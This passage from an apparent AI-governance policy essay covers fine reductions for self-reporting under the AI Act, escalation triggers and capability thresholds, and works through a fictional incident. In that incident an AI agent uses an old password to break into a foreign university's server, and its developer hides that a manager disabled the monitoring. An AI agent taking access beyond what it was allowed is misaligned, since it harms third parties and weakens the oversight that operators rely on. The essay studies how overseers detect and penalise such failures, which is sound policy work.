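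The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not stop the Commission from using a developer's incident report as grounds for fining that developer. When national authorities set fines under another part of the Act, they must consider whether the company reported the violation itself. The corresponding article on general-purpose models does not include this factor, although it requires the Commission to take a company's commitments into account. The Commission could fill the gap by publishing how much it intends to reduce fines for developers that report their own violations.

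### When to escalate

An overseer that decides each case separately can consider the circumstances, but developers can persuade it to give them one more chance every time. Fixed triggers make this harder. A missed deadline, an unexplained gap in the logs, a repeat of the same failure, or retaliation against an employee could each automatically lead to a more demanding inspection. The overseer should be slower to make penalties automatic, because a developer may have a good explanation.

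The procedure for stopping escalation matters too. Under the GATT trade agreement, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the report against it, and members authorised sanctions only once in the agreement's history. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization and reversed the rule. A panel's report now takes effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it, according to Downs and colleagues. An AI body could copy this, or the OPCW's similar rule for challenge inspections, though a host state could still keep inspectors out.

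Triggers can also depend on a model's abilities. In a statement reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing an agreed red line. Models below a threshold would need only limited tests, while those above it would need much stronger evidence of safety. States could require independent experts to approve that evidence before further training. The scientists also suggested making market access depend on compliance.

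The repeated game gives another reason for such thresholds. Developers that are close to a decisive advantage have less reason to protect a long relationship, so the overseer has to notice cheating sooner. It could ask for monthly instead of quarterly checks and shorten reporting deadlines. Neither change would imply wrongdoing by the developer, which makes both easier to agree on in advance.

### One report from start to finish

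Suppose a fictional developer, Larch, belongs to a system with separate safety and compliance teams. Larch must warn victims within 24 hours of noticing an incident, send the overseer a first report within three days, and send a full report within 30 days. If Larch reports a violation fully and on time, it pays a quarter of the normal fine. It pays no fine for an intrusion that nobody at Larch intended, provided it reports the intrusion in the same way.

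1. **Day 0.** Larch's monitoring system flags an agent that has used an old password to enter a university's server in another country. Larch stops the agent and copies the logs. It sends the overseer a digital fingerprint of the copy, which would reveal any later change.
2. **Day 1.** Larch telephones the university's security team and informs both national governments. The university closes the account and begins to work out what the agent read.
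3. **Day 3.** The first report reaches the safety team. It gives the time, the systems involved, what the agent was supposed to be doing and whether it is still running. The compliance team sees only that a report of this type arrived on time. A vetted outside group can read the whole file.
4. **Day 10.** Larch's engineers and the safety team find that the agent got the password from a testing tool that other developers also use. The safety team warns those developers without naming Larch, and two of them remove the tool.
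5. **Day 30.** The full report says that monitoring failed for a week before the intrusion, but does not explain why. The outside group points this out. The gap triggers a written question with a ten-day deadline.
6. **Day 40.** Larch has not answered, so the compliance team asks to see the logs. Larch's government objects to letting out details of the model. The two sides agree on managed access to the monitoring records alone, in a room at Larch's offices.
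7. **Day 55.** The records match the fingerprint from day 0 but do not show who switched off the monitor. The company that rents computers to Larch has its own record, which shows that a manager did it to speed up a training run. Larch's lawyers knew this by day 20.
8. **Day 90.** The government fines Larch €80 million for disabling the monitor and €40 million for concealing it. It charges nothing for the intrusion itself. The university claims the cost of its investigation separately.
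9. **Day 270.** Outside assessors have confirmed that no single manager can now switch off the monitor, and two quarterly checks have found no new gaps. The overseer returns Larch to its ordinary schedule.

If Larch had reported the manager's decision by day 30, the fine would have been €20 million, a quarter of the €80 million. By concealing it, Larch risked a fine of €120 million. Considering fines alone, concealment would have made sense only if Larch thought the chance of discovery was below 20/120, or about 17%. The computer company's record probably raised the chance well above that.

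Without that record, the compliance team would have had a week of missing monitoring data and no proof that anyone had caused it. If the rules required Larch to keep the data, the team could still have penalised it for failing to do so. If the government had refused access on day 40, the overseer could have told its other members, who could have required an independent evaluation before Larch sold its next model in their countries.
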